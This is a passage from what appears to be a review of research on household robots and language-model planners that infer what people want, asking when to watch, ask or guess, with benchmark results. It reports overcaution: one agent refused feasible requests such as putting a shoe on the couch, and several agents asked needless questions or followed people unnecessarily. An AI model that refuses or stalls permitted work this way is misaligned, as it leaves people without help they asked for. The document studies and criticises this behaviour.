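In moving-person tasks, the program also asks GPT-4o every 20 steps whether there is enough evidence to tell which room the person is walking towards and will stop in. If the model answers "Enough Evidence", it then chooses an action. If it answers "Not Enough Evidence", the robot follows the person until the next question. The program stops asking when the person stops or the robot loses track of her.

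To help GPT-4o answer, the program compares the person's latest position with her position 30 steps earlier and lists the rooms that lie ahead of her. In one sample prompt, the list still includes five of the house's eight rooms after the robot has followed her for 100 steps.

*Prompter* adapts an earlier household agent and uses GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It plans only once, at the start, so it checks whether there is enough evidence before it has seen much of the person's walk. If it finds too little, the plan starts with following her.

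### Results by task type

The scores below are averages over the 80 validation tasks of each type. With perfect perception, the agent always identifies what it sees and its grasps follow the simulator's ground truth, so failures come from its decisions.

| Perfect perception | Static | Moved object | Moving person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner, SPL | 79 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| Reasoner, success rate | 89% | 75.5% | 52.5% |
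| Prompter, SPL | 68.5 | 30.5 | 26 |
| Prompter, success rate | 70.5% | 41.5% | 40% |

Both agents handled static tasks fairly well and did worst when the person was moving. Some of Prompter's failures were unrelated to intent. It sometimes refused feasible requests, such as putting a shoe on the couch, with the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that request."

SPL makes the moving-person tasks look somewhat harder than they are. The oracle knows where the person will end up, so it never follows her, even when her words are ambiguous. An agent without that knowledge may have good reason to follow her, but doing so lowers its SPL. Success rates better measure whether she got what she asked for.

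### Clear requests went worse than ambiguous ones

The surprising result appears when the tasks are split by clarity. These are success rates with perfect perception:

| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner, moved object | 72% | 77% |
| Prompter, moved object | 58% | 31% |
| Reasoner, moving person | 15% | 75% |
| Prompter, moving person | 4% | 65% |

When the person was moving, both agents succeeded far more often if they could not tell from her words where she was going. This is surprising because one would expect ambiguous requests to be harder, as they were for Prompter when an object had moved. The overall averages imply that about 30 of the 80 moving-person tasks were clear, so Reasoner's 15% on those is only four or five successes, but a gap of 60 points is much too large to be chance.

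Min and colleagues explain that the models treated clear cases as ambiguous. When only one room fitted the hint, the planner still tended to answer that it lacked evidence, and the robot followed the person. Prompter did this almost every time. Reasoner made some attempt to distinguish clear cases from ambiguous ones but still tended to follow the person.

Reasoner also made the opposite mistake in ambiguous tasks, where it often decided too early that it had enough evidence and stopped watching. A different threshold would not fix both mistakes, because telling the model to be bolder would help with clear requests but make it stop watching even sooner in ambiguous tasks. The model needs to get better at distinguishing clear requests from ambiguous ones.

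The moved-object tasks have no evidence question, and an agent that is unsure where the cup went searches the likely rooms. Reasoner did about equally well on clear and ambiguous versions of these tasks. It had trouble with clear requests only in tasks with an evidence question, where it could explicitly doubt them.

Language models also labelled many clear instructions as unclear in Saad and colleagues' gem puzzles. Wan and colleagues' FISER model succeeded less often on clear requests when it named the person's subgoal, because of wrong guesses. In Situated Instruction Following, the failures on clear requests came instead from time spent avoiding a guess.

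### How far the scoring rule produces the gap

Much of the gap comes from the 50-step rule. Prompter behaved almost identically in both kinds of task, following the person and then fetching the object. This scored 65% on ambiguous tasks but 4% on clear ones, where it usually broke the rule. Without the rule, Prompter would probably have scored about as well on clear tasks as on ambiguous ones. The 65% also isn't evidence that Prompter recognised ambiguity, since an agent that always follows the person would do well on ambiguous tasks too.

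The rule is strict for Reasoner as well. In the sample prompt's log, the robot follows the person at steps 2, 22, 42 and so on. At that pace, it fails a clear task if Reasoner answers "Not Enough Evidence" three times in a row. If the robot reaches the person's last known position and can't see her, it turns on the spot 40 times to look for her, which alone could use up most of the allowance.

The sample prompts don't mention the limit or any other drawback of following, and they contain repeated warnings that the model's observations may be stale, incorrect or missing, so a cautious answer is reasonable. Min and colleagues did not publish results without the rule, or with a prompt that explains it, so it is unknown how much of Reasoner's gap would remain in either case.

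Some of the models' doubt may also have been justified. The reviewers judged whether a request was clear, but the models saw the house differently, as numbered rooms with lists of furniture, and had to work out which room was the kitchen. In the prompt about washing vegetables, all three rooms with a fridge also contain a bed, which suggests that this example comes from a run with imperfect perception. But even with perfect perception, Reasoner failed about nine static tasks, about four of them because it misidentified a room, such as a study.

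Needless following is still a fault, because a person who has said exactly where she will be has reason to be annoyed if the robot follows her down the hall before getting the cup. But the success rate counts a robot that follows her for 60 steps and then delivers the cup the same as one that never brings it, even though the first has done much better.

### When watching is worth the time

A robot could treat the choice as a comparison of costs. Suppose watching the person takes 50 steps, and going to the wrong room wastes 150. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works:

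| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Expected waste if it guesses | Cost of watching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bathroom | 5% | 7.5 steps | 50 steps | Go |
| Two equally likely bathrooms | 50% | 75 steps | 50 steps | Watch |

With these figures, watching is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong guess is above one third. Reasoner could not make this comparison explicitly because it asked GPT-4o to choose only between "Enough Evidence" and "Not Enough Evidence", with no estimate of how likely each room was and no penalty for a wrong guess.

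The robot also doesn't have to finish watching before it starts to help. If the person has to walk to her room anyway and the cup is in the kitchen, the robot could often fetch the cup first and look for her afterwards, since it moves about twice as fast as she does. In Online Watch-And-Help, a household test that *MindZero* (2026) uses, the helper keeps updating its guess about the person's goal while it assists her. The version of CLIPS that kept watching while it helped did the same.

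The agents in Situated Instruction Following also cannot ask the person which bathroom she means, although robots in *PACT* (2026), a test in the same simulator, can ask such questions.

### When the robot has to recognise things itself

Perfect perception is unrealistic, so Min and colleagues also ran the agents with software that identifies objects from images and a simple rule for picking them up. Success rates fell sharply:

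| Learned perception | Clear, moving person | Ambiguous, moving person |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 3% | 33% |
| Prompter | 0% | 30% |

The gap between clear and ambiguous requests remained, but Reasoner's advantage over Prompter nearly disappeared. Even when given the correct plan, the robot completed only 63% of moving-person tasks and 49% of each of the other two types, so perception alone limits what any planner can do here.

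Perception and planning mistakes also seem to make each other worse. Reasoner succeeded in 52.5% of moving-person tasks with perfect perception. If perception errors had only removed 37% of those successes, it would have scored about 33%, but it scored 21.5%. A wrong description of the house adds to the planner's uncertainty and can lead it to send the robot to the wrong room.

### Newer tests with a person to watch

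GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and a limited search found no results on this benchmark for models released in 2025 or 2026. Several newer tests cover parts of the same problem.

The closest test is by Liu, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-Plan*. A robot sees a series of pictures of a simulated person, such as one who switches on the television and walks towards the sofa. It must either deliver an item near where she will end up or put a stray item away without getting in her way. In the infer-first method, a model that takes images as well as text predicts her goal, and a conventional planning program then plans actions for both her and the robot. In the baseline, the same model writes both sets of actions directly. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 2,400 trials per method.

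| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model writes the actions directly | 35.5% |
| HINT-Plan | 69.7% |
| HINT-Plan, given the person's true goal | 96.4% |

The gain is large, but much of it probably comes from the planning program. In about half of its trials, the direct baseline failed because it proposed an impossible action, usually by leaving out the walk to the object. When the person was going to read a book, it kept adding an instruction to open the book, which the simulator doesn't allow, and it succeeded in 2% of the delivery trials. Liu and colleagues did not test the planning program without the predicted goal.

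HINT-Plan's success depended heavily on how much of the activity it had seen. It succeeded in 99.1% of trials when only the person's last action was missing, but in 25.5% when she was moving two items and the pictures showed only the first. For tidying a room, the direct baseline did better at delivery than HINT-Plan, with 32.5% against 24.5%. A robot in a home could wait a few seconds to see which item she picked up next, but here the pictures are fixed in advance.

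The success rate is also unusually demanding because a trial succeeds only if the joint plan, in which the program chooses the person's actions too, achieves both her true goal and the robot's. HINT-Plan completed 93.1% of the robot's own goals, and giving it her true goal raised this only to 96.4%. Wrong predictions therefore mostly harmed the part of the plan that a real person would carry out herself.

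Real footage is harder. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 3,000 videos of people handling objects at a table with instructions for a robot. Some instructions contain a reference that makes sense only to someone who watched the video. On these, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a correct plan 43.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 96.7% for people. When the clue was a gesture or another wordless signal, no model did better than 21.0%, while people reached 93.3%. The models could not follow the person or ask to see more, but the videos are scripted and tidy, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the gap.

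Hints can also be uncertain, unlike those in Situated Instruction Following. Chung, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *CSIR*, built a robot that delivers items in simulated offices, hospitals and a university building, using requests such as "he might be at the lab". It adjusts each hint according to how sure the speaker sounds:

- p(room) = α × p(room given the hint) + (1 − α) × p(room if all rooms are equally likely)

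The weight α runs from 0 for no confidence to 1 for full confidence. Suppose a building has four rooms and a hint, taken at face value, gives the lab a probability of 0.7. If the speaker sounds sure and α is 0.9, the lab's probability becomes about 0.66. If she sounds doubtful and α is 0.3, it drops to about 0.39. The robot combines the hints and plans a route that favours likely and nearby rooms.

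Chung and colleagues divided the length of the shortest possible route by the length of the route the robot took. The ratio was 0.46 with no hint, between 0.67 and 0.77 with hints about the recipient's habits or need for the item, and 0.80 with a report of where someone had last seen him. The explicit weights added little, since a language model that estimated all the probabilities at once, with the same route planner, averaged 0.60, against 0.62 for the full method. The recipient stays in one place, so the robot never has to decide whether to follow him.

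A fairer score for that decision would count both kinds of mistake. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that watch a video stream and step in without a spoken request. It reports needless interventions per minute and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. One system, Dispider, rarely stepped in needlessly, but its F1 score was 1.09% because it missed nearly every moment when it should have stepped in.

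Their system scored 42.43% when the kind of help the person wanted was known, with 0.04 needless interventions per minute. The small model underlying its timing component, without their training, scored 36.05% and intervened needlessly 8.48 times per minute. Their training data included long stretches in which the right response was to do nothing. The systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that models can learn when to hold back, which the prompts for Reasoner and Prompter did not teach them.

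## Asking the person instead of guessing

A robot can often work out what a person wants by watching what she does next, but watching takes time and may never reveal some preferences, such as which of two mugs she likes better. The robot can ask her instead, but each question interrupts her, and few people would keep a robot that asked about everything. People do ask each other for clarification, but not often. Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that such requests make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another.

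### When a question is worth its cost

An agent can weigh a question the way it weighs watching, by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, C the cost of a mistake and q the cost of a question:

- ask if (1 − p) × C > q

The left side is the average cost of guessing. Suppose the agent is 80% confident and a question costs 1. These numbers are invented, as are the costs in the table:

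| Example | Cost of a mistake | Average cost of guessing | Better choice | Confidence needed to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing out one of two piles of papers | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Ask | 90% |
| Bringing one of two mugs | 3 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | Guess | 67% |

An agent that is 80% confident in both cases should ask about the papers but guess about the mug. If it uses one confidence threshold for all requests, it will ask too often about mugs or too rarely about papers. CLIPS also considers how serious a mistake would be when it chooses an action, but it cannot ask questions.

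Goal inference affects whether the agent should ask, because it changes p. If the person's past actions raise the agent's confidence about the papers from 80% to 95%, the average loss from guessing is 0.5 and the agent can go ahead without asking. But the confidence has to be accurate. An agent that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time will skip the question and lose an average of 2, not the 0.5 it expected.

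The rule also assumes that the person's answer is correct. In the study by Dogan and colleagues, 20% of requests named the wrong place for an object. A robot that is already 80% sure which shelf a mug is on gains nothing by asking someone who is wrong 20% of the time and then following their answer.

### How an agent estimates its doubt

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. An agent can use these probabilities to measure its uncertainty by turning the request into a multiple-choice question. The model lists possible actions, labels them A, B, C and so on, and then picks a letter. The probability of each letter is the score for that action.

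Ivanova and colleagues describe several alternatives. Some earlier systems ask for help when the top two scores are close. LAP multiplies each score by an estimate of whether the robot can do the action safely with the objects in the room. LofreeCP, which doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers vary. The simplest method, Binary, has the model give one answer and label it "Certain" or "Uncertain".

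Any of these numbers can differ from the true chance of being right. For example, a model can be right about only 60% of the options it scores at 0.9.

### KnowNo and its threshold

KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, deals with unreliable scores by checking them against examples with known answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options likely to include the right one. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, build on KnowNo and set out the steps:

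1. Collect N calibration tasks for which the user's true intent is known.
2. For each task, have the model score the options, and record s = 1 − (the score of the right option). A large s means that the model gave the right option little credit.
3. Sort the values of s from smallest to largest. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, take the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q̂.
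4. For a new request, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

In an invented example with nine calibration tasks, the model gave the right option scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, the position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest s is 0.65, so the threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, the second-lowest score among the right options.

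Suppose a tenth request comes from the same source as the other nine. The score of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It falls below 0.35 only if it ranks in the bottom two, which has a 20% chance. So the right option stays in the set at least 80% of the time, even if the model's scores are poor.

Suppose the request is "Bring me that soda" and the model scores Coke at 0.50, Sprite at 0.40 and an apple at 0.10. The agent keeps Coke and Sprite and asks which one the person wants. With scores of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, it would fetch the Coke without asking. If worse calibration had produced a threshold of 0.08, the agent would also have kept the apple in the first case and included it in the question. A weak model does not break the guarantee, but the person has to answer more questions and consider more irrelevant choices.

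### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee counts a request as a success if the right option is among those the agent keeps, whether or not it had to ask. An agent that kept every option would nearly always succeed on this measure, but it would ask before every action. A success rate from KnowNo therefore means little without the number of questions the agent asked.

The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so an agent with an 85% target could get nearly every clear request right and fail on half of the vague ones. The true success rate depends on which tasks are in the calibration set. With 400 tasks and an 85% target, it would typically differ from the target by about two points.

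The bigger problem for a household is the assumption that new requests resemble the calibration tasks. A robot calibrated on one set of kitchens has no guarantee in a home whose owners speak differently or keep other things in their cupboards. The method can also only filter options the model has generated, so no threshold can recover what the person wants if the model left it out.

Finally, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. The agent applies the same standard when choosing between mugs as when choosing between bowls for the microwave, one of which is metal. Under the cost rule, it should need much more confidence for the microwave request. Ivanova and colleagues mention a later extension of KnowNo that takes this risk into account.

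### Reasoning before scoring

KnowNo scores the options without first reasoning about why one of them might be right. Liang and colleagues add that step in a method they call introspective planning.

The method starts with a collection of worked examples. For each of 400 tasks, a language model receives the request, the scene, some possible actions and the actions that people marked as valid, and it explains why those actions are valid. When a new request comes in, the agent finds the three examples with the most similar wording and adds them to its prompt. The model lists possible actions and reasons about which ones fit the request and are safe. It can then name the valid options directly, or the agent can score them and apply a conformal threshold. The agent has no record of what the person has been doing, so it infers their intent from the words, the scene and the examples.

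Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 household tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, the same OpenAI model that Wan and colleagues used. Some requests were clear and some ambiguous, and some seemed ambiguous until one thought about safety. For example, a request to heat food in "a bowl" has only one sensible reading if the choice is between metal and plastic. The two methods with a threshold had a target success rate of 85%. All figures are percentages:

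| Method | Right option kept | Asked | Asked about a clear request | Wrong when it did not ask | Acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 1.0 |
| Introspective planning with threshold | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 1.5 |
| Introspective planning, direct answer | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Plain prompt, direct answer | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 2.5 |
| Plain prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 87.5 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 4.0 |
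| Retrieved reasoning, no human answers | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 4.0 |

KnowNo and introspective planning with a threshold have similar success rates because the calibration aims both at 85%. But KnowNo asked unnecessary questions about half of the clear requests, compared with one in sixteen for introspective planning. Introspective planning's reasoning made its scores more accurate, so the threshold could be stricter and fewer wrong options got through.

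The unsafe rate was 1.0% for KnowNo (two tasks in 200) and 1.5% for introspective planning (three tasks), a difference that could easily be chance. KnowNo also had fewer opportunities to do something unsafe, since it acted without asking in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. It offered the person an unsafe option in 7% of its option sets, compared with 3% for introspective planning.

KnowNo is essentially the plain prompt with a conformal threshold added to provide a guarantee. The threshold raised success by two points, within the margin of error, but raised the rate of needless questions on clear requests from 3.8% to 51.3%. Introspective planning also did better without the threshold on every measure except the overall number of questions. The version without the threshold has no guarantee, though, and its test tasks came from the same collection as its worked examples, so it might do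 worse in an unfamiliar house than it did in these tests.

The last three rows show whether reasoning about intent before acting helps. Telling the model to think step by step raised success from 82.5% to 87.5%, but the model also asked more needless questions and acted unsafely slightly more often. Retrieving similar reasoning that the model had written without seeing the right answers added almost nothing. Success reached 96.5% only with explanations based on answers that people had marked, so most of the gain seems to come from the human answers rather than the reasoning itself. Liang and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough for satisfactory results.

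The published figures are slightly inconsistent, so the exact rates need some caution. Another method in the comparison had a needless-question rate of 1.3%, which implies at least 75 clear requests among the 200. But the direct version of introspective planning asked 135 questions, none of them needless, which leaves at most 65 clear requests. An error of this size would not remove the gap between 51% and 6%.

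### Which kitchen requests need a question

AmbiK, the kitchen dataset by Ivanova and colleagues, is a harder test than Liang and colleagues' small scenes. Its scenes have about 23 objects on average, and its requests take several steps. A typical pair of clear and ambiguous requests is "Fill the glass food storage container with honey" and "Fill the food storage container with honey". Language models wrote the pairs, and three people from the research team checked them.

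The right response to the ambiguous requests depends on the person's preference (42%), common sense (42.5%) or safety (15.5%). Ivanova and colleagues hold that only preference requests should always lead to a question, because the robot can work out the other answers from general knowledge but can't predict people's preferences. HandMeThat's Level 4 requests have the same difficulty as preference requests.

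Under the cost rule, an agent should not always ask. If two mugs are equally likely to be the right one and the wrong choice carries a penalty of 1.5, guessing has an average penalty of 0.75, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking. Most people would accept either mug from a guest helping in the kitchen. The scoring also counts every question about safety as a mistake, although Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question less annoying when it concerns safety. The cost rule would often favour asking in these cases because safety mistakes carry a higher penalty.

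They tested KnowNo, LAP, LofreeCP and Binary, along with a baseline that never asks. Each method that uses a threshold had 100 calibration tasks and a target success rate of 80%, and the test used 800 tasks. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all of them old and two of them small. The table gives the percentage of requests about which each method asked:

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
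|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal behaviour in AmbiK | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75 | 77 | 77 | 81 |

Some methods asked often and others never, but none asked noticeably more often about preferences than about clear requests. KnowNo with Llama-3-8B did about as well as chance.

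Ivanova and colleagues also checked whether each method kept more options for the ambiguous version of a request than for the clear one. LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B did best, keeping more in 44% of pairs. This doesn't show much ability, because a method that kept a random number of options each time could score up to 50%.

KnowNo never asked for help when it used GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was very confident even when it was wrong. The calibrated threshold rounded to zero. With 100 calibration tasks and a target of 80%, this means that GPT-4 gave the right option almost no probability, or did not list it, in at least 20 of them. Even with a threshold that low, only one option passed, because GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on a single option, so its scores held almost no information about when to ask.

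A separate measure looks at whether the options a method kept contained the key words of the right action, such as "glass" for the honey container. These are percentages of the key words found:

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 36 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 29 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
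| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 30 |
| Binary, GPT-4 | 69 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
| Binary, Llama-3-8B | 58 | 62 | 37 | 32 |

The Binary method usually did best, although it gives only one answer and the other methods can keep several. Most methods found fewer key words when the request was ambiguous.

Two of the published results look like artefacts. Binary's help rate is zero throughout because the measure counts an agent as asking only if it keeps more than one option, which Binary never does. The baseline that never asks found none of the key words with any model, even for clear requests. Binary also gives a single answer but found up to 87% of them, so the baseline's zeros probably come from a fault in its set-up or scoring. They are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion that one best guess is never enough.

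Ivanova and colleagues also ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on 300 tasks from the original KnowNo study. The options KnowNo kept included the right one 79% of the time, close to the original 87%, but it had to ask the person about at least 80% of the tasks. Those tasks involve three or four objects and a single step, so the results are weak evidence of how KnowNo would perform in a full kitchen.

### One reading or one question

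Smart homes pose a similar problem. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 text tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Models are instructed to act if only one device, function and setting fit the request, and to ask one short question if several readings fit or a key detail is missing.

Under this rule, whether the model asks depends on how many ways a request can be read, regardless of how much a wrong guess would matter. In an example from the prompt, the user mentions that the living room is a little hot, and the room has a fan and an air conditioner. The model is supposed to ask which one to adjust, though many people would be happy if the robot just turned on the fan.

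Some of the 150 ambiguous tasks are complaints, such as "The room is too dark." Others describe a situation ("I am going to rest for a while") or leave out a detail, such as how long the oven should heat up lunch. GPT-5 judged whether each question was reasonable and necessary, and agreed with human reviewers on 98% of a sample of 200 answers.

The researchers ran 13 models in two settings. In the one-shot setting, the model received the full state of the home and had to give a complete answer at once. In the interactive setting, it received only lists of rooms and devices and looked up the rest with software tools before acting. The table shows four of the models. The counts in the last two columns cover the whole benchmark and are available only for the one-shot setting.

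| Model | Ambiguous tasks, one-shot | Ambiguous tasks, interactive | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 85 | 26 |

The models broke the rule in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 asked too often, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted too readily, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made both mistakes about equally often. Since every model had the same instructions, the wording of the rule cannot be the only cause.

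Twelve of the 13 models did better on ambiguous tasks in the interactive setting, even though the one-shot prompt already contained everything about the home. Looking up the relevant devices one at a time may have made the possible interpretations of a request easier to see. The format could also explain part of the gain, because a one-shot answer had to follow a strict layout that included a label for asking or acting, while an interactive model could reply in a sentence.

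In the interactive setting, DeepSeek-V3.2 handled 98.7% of ambiguous tasks in the smallest homes but 63.3% in the largest. Turning off its step-by-step reasoning lowered its score across all ambiguous tasks by about six points in the interactive setting and nine in the one-shot setting. This fits the idea that working out the intent before answering helps, but with 150 tasks neither drop is large enough to be sure of.

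### A robot that asks and does not infer

Unlike FISER and CLIPS, *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) asks the person about an ambiguous request instead of guessing. It handles new requests that arrive while a household robot is busy with another job. Before fitting a request into its plan, the robot checks whether each action matches exactly one of its skills and whether the place is stated or can only be one place. If either check fails, the robot asks a question with a short list of possible answers, then rewrites the request to include the missing detail.

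Zhang and colleagues tested the decisions on 120 written episodes. In each one, the robot must merge the new request into its current trip, put it off, interrupt its work, or ask the person. In 21 episodes the right response is to ask, for instance after "Bring me my mug" or "Stash the spare keys somewhere safe."

With Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, CIRRA chose correctly in 74.2% of episodes. The same model choosing directly among the four responses was right in 59.2%, and the best method that rewrote the whole plan was right in 44.2%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap between CIRRA and direct choice shrank to about four points (91.6% against 87.5%).

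These scores mostly measure scheduling, and the paper gives no separate result for the 21 episodes that need a question. Ten of those are among the 20 episodes about taking out waste. CIRRA got 19 of the 20 right, so it must have asked in at least nine of the ten. Zhang and colleagues also report that most of CIRRA's 31 errors ended in a question, which means it asked at least 16 needless questions in the 99 episodes that did not call for one. They regard this as a safe way to fail. It is safer than throwing away the wrong box, but the person still has to answer.

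The test cannot show whether asking is better than inferring, because its answer key marks some inferences as wrong. Under its design rules, vague words for a destination never identify a room, so the robot has to ask after "The kitchen recycling goes out too". A person would probably know where the recycling goes, and a robot that had seen somebody take it out last week could know too. Zhang and colleagues also tried CIRRA on a real humanoid robot, but those 125 trials included no ambiguous requests.

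### Looking first and then asking

A robot can ask a more useful question if it knows what the choices are. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REAL, a simulated home where the robot starts with a list of furniture but no list of objects, and explores with a camera. When a user asks for some snacks from the dining table, the robot goes there, finds bread and two different donuts, and asks which she would like. She chooses the white donut. If the robot had asked before looking at the table, its question would have been much vaguer.

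The simulated user is a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gives an ambiguous request, keeps track of what the robot has seen and done, and answers questions according to a profile of what the person wants. Simulated users make it possible to test and train a robot on many conversations, but this one is easier to deal with than most people because its profile limits it to objects in the scene, so it never asks for something that has run out.

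Mi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples and then by trial and error. They tested it on 241 tasks of four kinds, one of which requires talking to the user. The model succeeded in 56.9% of these interactive tasks, more than the leading commercial models they tried. To succeed, the robot had to find the objects, ask about them and carry the right one, so the score does not show how many failures came from a bad question or from not asking. On a real two-armed robot, the system completed 47 of 60 household tasks.

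## Working out the task from the whole house scene

Sometimes the state of the house shows a robot what a person left out of a request, so it doesn't need to watch them or ask questions. In an example from Li and colleagues, rain is coming into a grandmother's office. She mentions only her cup and the small table, but the open window and the dirt on both items show the robot what else to do.

### What the robot states before it plans

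Li and colleagues call the missing information the *executable task structure*. In the grandmother's case it looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Relevant objects | The window, the table, the cup and the office |
| Target conditions | Window closed, table clean, cup clean, cup on the table |
| Process requirements | Close the window before cleaning the table; clean the table and the cup before putting the cup on the table |

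The process requirements are separate because the final state doesn't show the order of events. A robot could put the cup on the grimy table, lift it to wipe underneath and put it back, and the room would look just as if it had wiped the table first.

Their method, TaskGround, works in four steps:

1. **Reduce the scene.** A program lists the kinds of object in each room with their states, such as open or dirty. A language model picks those that might matter for the request. The program then retrieves their full descriptions, along with the rooms, containers and surfaces around them.
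2. **State the task.** The model receives the request and the reduced scene, and writes an ordered list of conditions such as CLEAN(table) and ON(cup, table). It doesn't write any actions.
3. **Complete the list.** Fixed rules add conditions that the model may have missed, such as closing a dishwasher before starting it.
4. **Carry it out.** An ordinary program turns each condition into actions and adds routine steps, such as opening the freezer before taking something out of it.

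TaskGround uses only two prompts to a language model, without training it for the task. In the larger test home, the two prompts total about 4,700 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), compared with about 84,300 for the full description of the home.

### Scores with and without the stated task

To test the method, Li and colleagues built FullHome, a set of 400 tasks. Three hundred take place in a single VirtualHome apartment whose contents vary by task. The other 100 use houses from BEHAVIOR, the project that supplied HandMeThat's goals. The robot knows the state of every object from the start. In the comparison condition, the model reads the whole scene and the request and writes the actions directly.

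These are the success rates in the VirtualHome apartment. Goal tasks require only the right final state, while process tasks also require the right order.

| Model | Goal tasks, direct | Goal tasks, TaskGround | Process tasks, direct | Process tasks, TaskGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 73.5% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 57.0% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 49.0% | 5% | 37% |
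| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 48.5% | 2% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 63.0% | 15% | 36% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5.0% | 43.5% | 1% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 37.0% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 10% | 29% |

With TaskGround, every model improved on both kinds of task. They all improved in the BEHAVIOR houses too, by 12 to 42 points. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough for a family to run on its own hardware without sending a description of the home to a company, went from no successes on goal tasks to slightly more than GPT-5 achieved without TaskGround. GPT-5, the best model without TaskGround, gained the least on goal tasks, at 28 points.

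### Whether the gain comes from the shorter scene

GPT-4 Turbo did much better in HandMeThat when Wan and colleagues removed irrelevant objects, so shortening the scene might explain TaskGround's gains. To check, Li and colleagues ran a version that reduces the scene but still has the model write the actions directly. They measured the share of each task's hidden conditions that the robot achieved:

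| | GPT-5, goal | GPT-5, process | Qwen3.5-9B, goal | Qwen3.5-9B, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene, direct actions | 77.9% | 49.8% | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Reduced scene, direct actions | 81.8% | 49.3% | 43.8% | 15.8% |
| Full TaskGround | 91.2% | 67.2% | 79.3% | 52.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the steps after the scene is shortened. Shortening the scene accounts for about 4 points of GPT-5's 13-point gain on goal tasks and 26 of Qwen's 61. On process tasks, it did nothing for GPT-5 and made Qwen worse. Qwen had more relevant objects to work with, so it wrote longer plans, which a missing step could stop entirely.

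However, besides stating the task, those steps add the fixed rules and leave the choice of actions to a program that encodes what each action requires. Several of the published failures of the direct method had nothing to do with intent. When told to bring bread to somebody on the couch, GPT-4o wrote "bread_id" where the bread's number should have been, and GPT-4.1 tried to pick up the bread from the wrong spot without opening the freezer it was in. In another task, both models tried to switch off a ceiling lamp that has no switch.

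A person planned to make a sandwich at the kitchen counter and drink some water at the dining table, and she wanted the area ready. GPT-4o wiped the surfaces but didn't wash the dirty cup, clearly failing to infer that she would need it for the water.

When Li and colleagues removed the fixed rules but kept the program that writes the actions, stating the conditions still brought large gains for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen. They didn't test a model that states the conditions and then writes its own actions, so their results don't show how much stating the task helps by itself. HINT-Plan doesn't show this either, because it predicted the person's goal and passed it to a planning program.

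The reduced-scene version also tests more than shortening. Its prompt instructs the model to break the request into goals and list the objects each one needs, and gives hints, such as that setting up for work involves a computer, keyboard and mouse. The model has to make a first guess at the task to shorten the scene, so part of the gain credited to shortening may come from inference.

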